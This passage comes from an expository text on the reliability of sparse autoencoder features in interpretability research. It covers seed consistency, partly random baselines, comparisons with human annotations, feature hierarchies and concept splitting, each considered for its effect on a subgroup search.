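3. Count a feature as shared if both matchings give it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

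A feature without such a partner fails the check, as most did in comparisons of two SAEs. Two SAEs with about 33,000 features each, trained on the small language model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features. Two with 131,000 features each, trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one had no partner in the other eight. Longer training increased the shared fraction, while larger dictionaries and more active features per item reduced it. SAEs that penalise the sum of the strengths shared a larger fraction of their features than those with a top-k limit.

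A feature that fails the check can still be meaningful. One unmatched feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and that description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where the feature was active. On average, though, features that returned in more runs had better descriptions. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides up a representation in a useful way but does not give a complete list of the features a model uses.

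Peng and colleagues' theory of atomic features offers a partial defence. It predicts that a small dictionary contains the most common features, and that larger dictionaries keep these and add rarer ones. To test this, they trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on the representations of 90 million texts. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature SAEs had a counterpart in every larger SAE, and common features were more likely to persist. SAEs trained on different collections of texts shared 26% to 59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for principal components.

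Both sets of results can be true. Even if all 4,096 features persisted, they would match only 3% of the features in the largest dictionary. The 70% figure also comes from a looser test, which compared only the decoder's directions. The defence suggests that common features are safer than rare ones, so a minimum subgroup size may make a subgroup search more stable as well as less noisy.

An analyst can also compare the items that two features select. For a subgroup, this overlap matters more than how similar the features' directions are. If a feature selects 100 headlines and its best match after retraining with a new seed selects only 20 of them, the subgroup depends on the seed.

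### More consistent dictionaries

*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the instability to the encoder. The encoder computes all the strengths in a single pass, so they only approximate the best strengths for the current dictionary, and training then uses them to update the dictionary. In one test with 3,072 known features, an SAE recovered the directions almost perfectly, but its strengths correlated with the true ones at only 0.83. Recalculating the strengths separately for each item, with the dictionary fixed, raised the correlation to 0.975.

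ConSDL does this recalculation throughout training. For each item, it finds the strengths that best balance reconstruction against sparsity. The sparsity penalty makes the nonzero strengths too small, so ConSDL re-estimates them without it before updating the dictionary. Another penalty makes similar features less likely to be active together.

Across four image and language models, matched directions from different seeds had an average similarity of 0.84, and their strengths had an average correlation of 0.78. These figures are 17.6% and 35.9% higher than the averages for six types of SAE, but only 1.9% and 13.3% higher than the best SAE on each measure. The method needs more computing time, and Choi and colleagues tested it only on small models. It was about as good as ordinary SAEs at using a few features to detect labelled concepts.

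Consistency alone is weak evidence, since a method can make the same mistake every time. Principal component analysis, for example, returns the same directions every time it runs on the same data, even if each direction mixes several concepts. But in the tests with known features, more consistent methods also recovered those features better, with a correlation between consistency and recovery of 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for strengths.

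A stricter check is whether a feature also appears in other models. Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one shared dictionary for three image models and a private dictionary for the features specific to each. A learned gate sets how much of each feature's strength goes to the shared dictionary. The shared dictionary alone explained 54% of the variation in the models' representations, and adding the private ones raised this to 60%. The shared dictionary also explained about 50% of the variation for CLIP, which was not used in training.

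A feature that works in several models is less likely to be a quirk of one. However, the training explicitly rewards agreement between the models, so some of the agreement comes from the method. Models trained on similar photographs may also learn the same shortcuts.

### Comparing with partly random dictionaries

Among tens of thousands of features, some will fit a concept by chance. To measure how well an SAE can do by chance, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, prevented parts of it from learning. One version froze the decoder's directions at their random starting values, and another froze the encoder's. A third let the decoder's directions change but kept their cosine similarity to the starting values at 0.8 or more.

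If the usual scores measure what training has discovered, trained SAEs should clearly beat these baselines. On the language model Gemma 2 2B, the headline results were close:

| Score | Trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

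For the second row, one language model described each feature, and another used the description to judge which of 100 texts activated the feature. Half of the texts did, so random guessing would score 0.5.

The strongest baseline was only partly random, because its directions could turn by up to 37 degrees (a similarity of 0.8) and its encoder could learn freely. SAEs with completely fixed decoder directions explained only 58% of the variation and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on changing facts. The results therefore show that a high score is poor evidence that a method has discovered concepts in the data, but not that a random dictionary is as good as a trained one.

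Tests on artificial data supported this. Korznikov and colleagues hid 3,200 known features in representations of 100 numbers, with about 20 active at a time. Three of the four types of SAE explained about two thirds of the variation but found almost none of the features, and one of them found only 3. The fourth type, with a top-k limit, found 99.9%, but this fell to 43% when some features were much rarer than others. The features the SAEs found were nearly all common ones.

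Such results depend heavily on the setting. In Choi and colleagues' artificial data, a top-k SAE's directions had an average similarity of 0.98 to the true ones with 3,072 features, but only 0.18 with 12,288. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing how researchers evaluate SAEs, not rejecting SAEs.

In a subgroup search, the analyst can repeat the whole procedure, including the naming and the test on new items, with a partly random SAE. The check fails if this SAE produces as many confirmed subgroups as the trained one, with equally large differences. Those subgroups could still be real, because a random direction may happen to correlate with a real property, and the final test measures the named property directly. But the analyst could not cite the trained SAE's dictionary as evidence that the property is a natural way to divide the data.

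### Comparing features with human annotations

If people have labelled the images, the analyst can check whether features correspond to those labels. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, did this with photographs of birds labelled with 312 attributes and everyday scenes labelled with 80 kinds of object. For each attribute, they found the feature with the highest F1 score against the labels. They then used "or" to combine it with up to two more features that covered images it had missed. They subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size, because larger dictionaries match more labels by chance.

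A feature can match an attribute only because it responds to something that accompanies that attribute. To test this, the researchers had an image model change one attribute, such as a bird's belly from solid to striped, and leave everything else alone. In that example, the edit should activate the features matched to "striped belly" and deactivate those matched to "solid belly".

Suppose there are 100 such pairs of photographs. The "striped" features switch on in 60 and off in 5, a net gain of 0.55. The "solid" features switch off in 50 and on in 10, a net loss of 0.40. The score is the gain plus the loss, 0.95 out of a possible 2. A score near zero is a failure because it means the features do not follow the attribute itself.

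Trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) passed, while untrained ones scored close to zero. A popular alternative, the monosemanticity score, measures whether the images that activate a feature resemble one another in a model's representations. It hardly distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones.

The two tests by Klotz and colleagues sometimes gave conflicting results. For top-k SAEs on the bird photographs, the match with the labels improved until the dictionary had 2,048 features, but the response to edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. The researchers tried dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 features and recommend moderate sizes. The edits are also imperfect. In a blind review, people rejected about 11% of a sample of bird pairs that had passed the automatic check.

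Annotations help less with new discoveries, because a feature that matches no label may be noise or a concept nobody labelled. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) avoids labels by captioning the patches of each image. A language model infers a feature's concept from the patch captions and the feature's strengths in five images, then predicts its strengths on the patches of ten others. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual strengths, and a user study supported its use. Standard measures, such as sparsity and reconstruction quality, did not correlate with this score or with one another, so none of them can replace it.

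### Testing general and specific features together

An analyst who reports a subgroup of "tennis racket" photographs should know whether the finding applies to tennis in general. This requires the SAE's "tennis racket" and "tennis" features to be sensibly related, and Grandien and colleagues measured how often SAE features are. They linked a general feature to a specific one if the general feature was active in at least 90% of the cases where the specific one was, giving more weight to stronger activations. They built hierarchies of these links from 500,000 images and evaluated them on another 500,000.

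The table shows four of the six types of SAE they trained on CLIP's representations, each with about 6,140 features.

| Type of SAE | Features in the hierarchy | General features with linked specific ones | Features at the third level or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 2,120 | 225 | 80 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionary sizes | 1,012 | 99 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested limits on active features | 3,341 | 1,372 | 1,147 |
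| Two levels fixed in advance | 6,137 | 361 | 0 |

Only one type of SAE produced many features below the second level. One of its hierarchies divided birds into kinds and then chickens into roosters, hens and eggs, although it also placed angels under birds. Fixing the levels in advance did not help, because the features meant to be specific were generally no more specific than their parents. Matching-pursuit SAEs, which select features one at a time, produced no hierarchy on CLIP.

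For a single subgroup, the check fails if the general feature is often inactive where the specific one is active, or if the specific concept is not a kind of the general one. The second condition needs human judgement. Grandien and colleagues estimate how specific a feature is from its monosemanticity score, which hardly distinguished trained from untrained SAEs in tests by Klotz and colleagues. Grandien and colleagues compared their structural measures with the known hierarchy of ImageNet, but also recommend inspecting the results by hand.

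Larger dictionaries may do better, as Peng and colleagues predicted. They tested SAEs on three known hierarchies (initial letters, places and biological species), and average recovery at every level was best with 65,536 or 131,072 features. The largest SAE on Gemini's embedding model contained 114,762 pairs of general and specific features, including a chain from food to potatoes to hash browns.

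### One concept split among many features

In the test with initial letters, a concept split into narrower features as the dictionary grew. With 512 features, a single feature for words beginning with "a" was active on 96% of words beginning with "ab" and 88% of those beginning with "ap". With 2,048 features, the best feature for "a" was active on only 24% and 34% of them, and new features for "ab" and "ap" were active on most of the rest.

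Such splitting can hide a real effect from a subgroup search. Suppose 250 of 5,000 held-out headlines mention an animal, and 155 of those 250 (62%) succeeded, compared with 50% of the others. The dictionary has no feature for animals in general, only separate ones for dogs, cats, horses, birds and fish. Each is active on 50 headlines, of which 31 succeeded.

| Selector | Headlines | Success rate | Quality (α = 0.5) | p-value |
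|---|---|---|---|---|
| any animal | 250 | 0.62 | 0.025 | 0.0002 |
| dogs, or any other single animal | 50 | 0.62 | 0.011 | 0.11 |

The general concept easily passes the threshold of 0.0025 for 20 tests, but none of its five parts passes even at the ordinary 5% level. From the parts alone, the analyst would conclude that animals make no difference, although the success rate is the same in every row. The parts might not even be tested, because their quality scores are less than half the general concept's. Joining the parts with "and" would select almost nothing.

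Joining the features with "or" restores the effect, but the analyst must choose which ones to join without looking at their success rates. There are about 75 million ways to choose five features from 100, so the best-looking combination would seem impressive by chance. It is safer to join features that have similar directions or related names. Another option is to have a language model judge the broader property, "mentions an animal", on the new headlines. The check fails if the joined group shows a clear difference that its parts do not, because the dictionary has divided the concept too finely for the search.

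One cause of splitting is a low limit on active features. When Peng and colleagues allowed their smaller SAEs as many active features as the largest, the general "a" feature no longer disappeared. The feature also returned in much larger dictionaries, as their theory predicts.

*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) describes another reason that image SAEs split concepts. An ordinary SAE's loss adds up a separate error and sparsity penalty for every patch, which amounts to assuming that the concepts in one patch are independent of those in its neighbours. But a dog usually covers several adjacent patches. Shuffling the patches would leave the loss unchanged, so training does not favour one feature that covers the whole dog over two that cover alternate pieces of it.

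Suppose a dog fills four patches in a row. A single "dog" feature could have a strength of 1 on all four, or features A and B could alternate, with one at 1 while the other is at 0. If both solutions reconstruct the patches equally well, the ordinary loss is the same. A penalty equal to the sum of squared differences in strength between neighbouring patches would be 0 for the single feature. For A and B it would be 6, because both features change by 1 across each of the three neighbouring pairs.

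The proposed remedy, Spatial-SAE, uses a penalty of this kind. It divides each patch's strengths into a smooth part, which should agree with the neighbouring patches, and a local part for edges and small objects. On artificial data with known concepts, it improved recovery in 288 of 300 settings, but these data favoured the method because they combined smooth and local patterns in the way it assumes. On the image model DINOv2, the features also covered objects more completely and matched concepts better for all four types of SAE tested, though the reconstruction lost some fine detail.

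The benefit for a subgroup search depends on how the analyst combines activations across patches. If A and B alternate across a large dog, both still reach their maximum somewhere in the photograph, so a selector based on the maximum works with either. But each feature's average is halved, and a small dog may activate only one of the two. Spatial-SAE also does not address splitting between photographs, where poodles and terriers have separate features.

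A more consistent dictionary may split concepts further. On CLIP, Choi and colleagues found five ConSDL features that resembled a single "beer bottle" feature in an ordinary SAE, including ones for bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. A "golden retriever" feature in a small ConSDL dictionary corresponded to six in a larger one, for properties such as fur, tails and muzzle shapes. Because these features overlap, they divide an effect less cleanly than the five animals do, but a dictionary that passes the seed check may still split concepts.

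### The same checks for predicates and latent variables

The studies above tested SAEs and similar dictionaries, but most of their checks have a counterpart for the other kinds of candidate concept.

| Check | Predicates | Latent variables |
|---|---|---|
| Another seed | Propose predicates from different samples and compare the items they select | Retrain and match variables by the correlation of their values, ignoring the sign |
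| Random baseline | Shuffle the target values before asking for proposals | Use an untrained encoder |
| Annotations | Compare the judgements with human labels and test edited pairs | Compare the values with human labels and test edited pairs |
| Hierarchy | Check that items with the specific property also have the general one | Make the same comparison after choosing cut-offs |
| Splitting | Judge one broader predicate on new items | Test whether several variables together predict a label much better than any one alone |

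Earlier results suggest that some of these checks would catch real problems. In the single-pass test by Truetsch and colleagues, some answers still appeared after the shuffling, so they would have failed the random baseline. Retraining is especially important for latent variables, because the seed often mattered more than a good choice of settings in experiments by Locatello and colleagues. An untrained encoder is also a useful comparison, since Kutluozen and colleagues recovered known quantities almost perfectly from networks with random weights. A match with human labels is therefore evidence of learning only if it is clearly better than the match from an untrained encoder.
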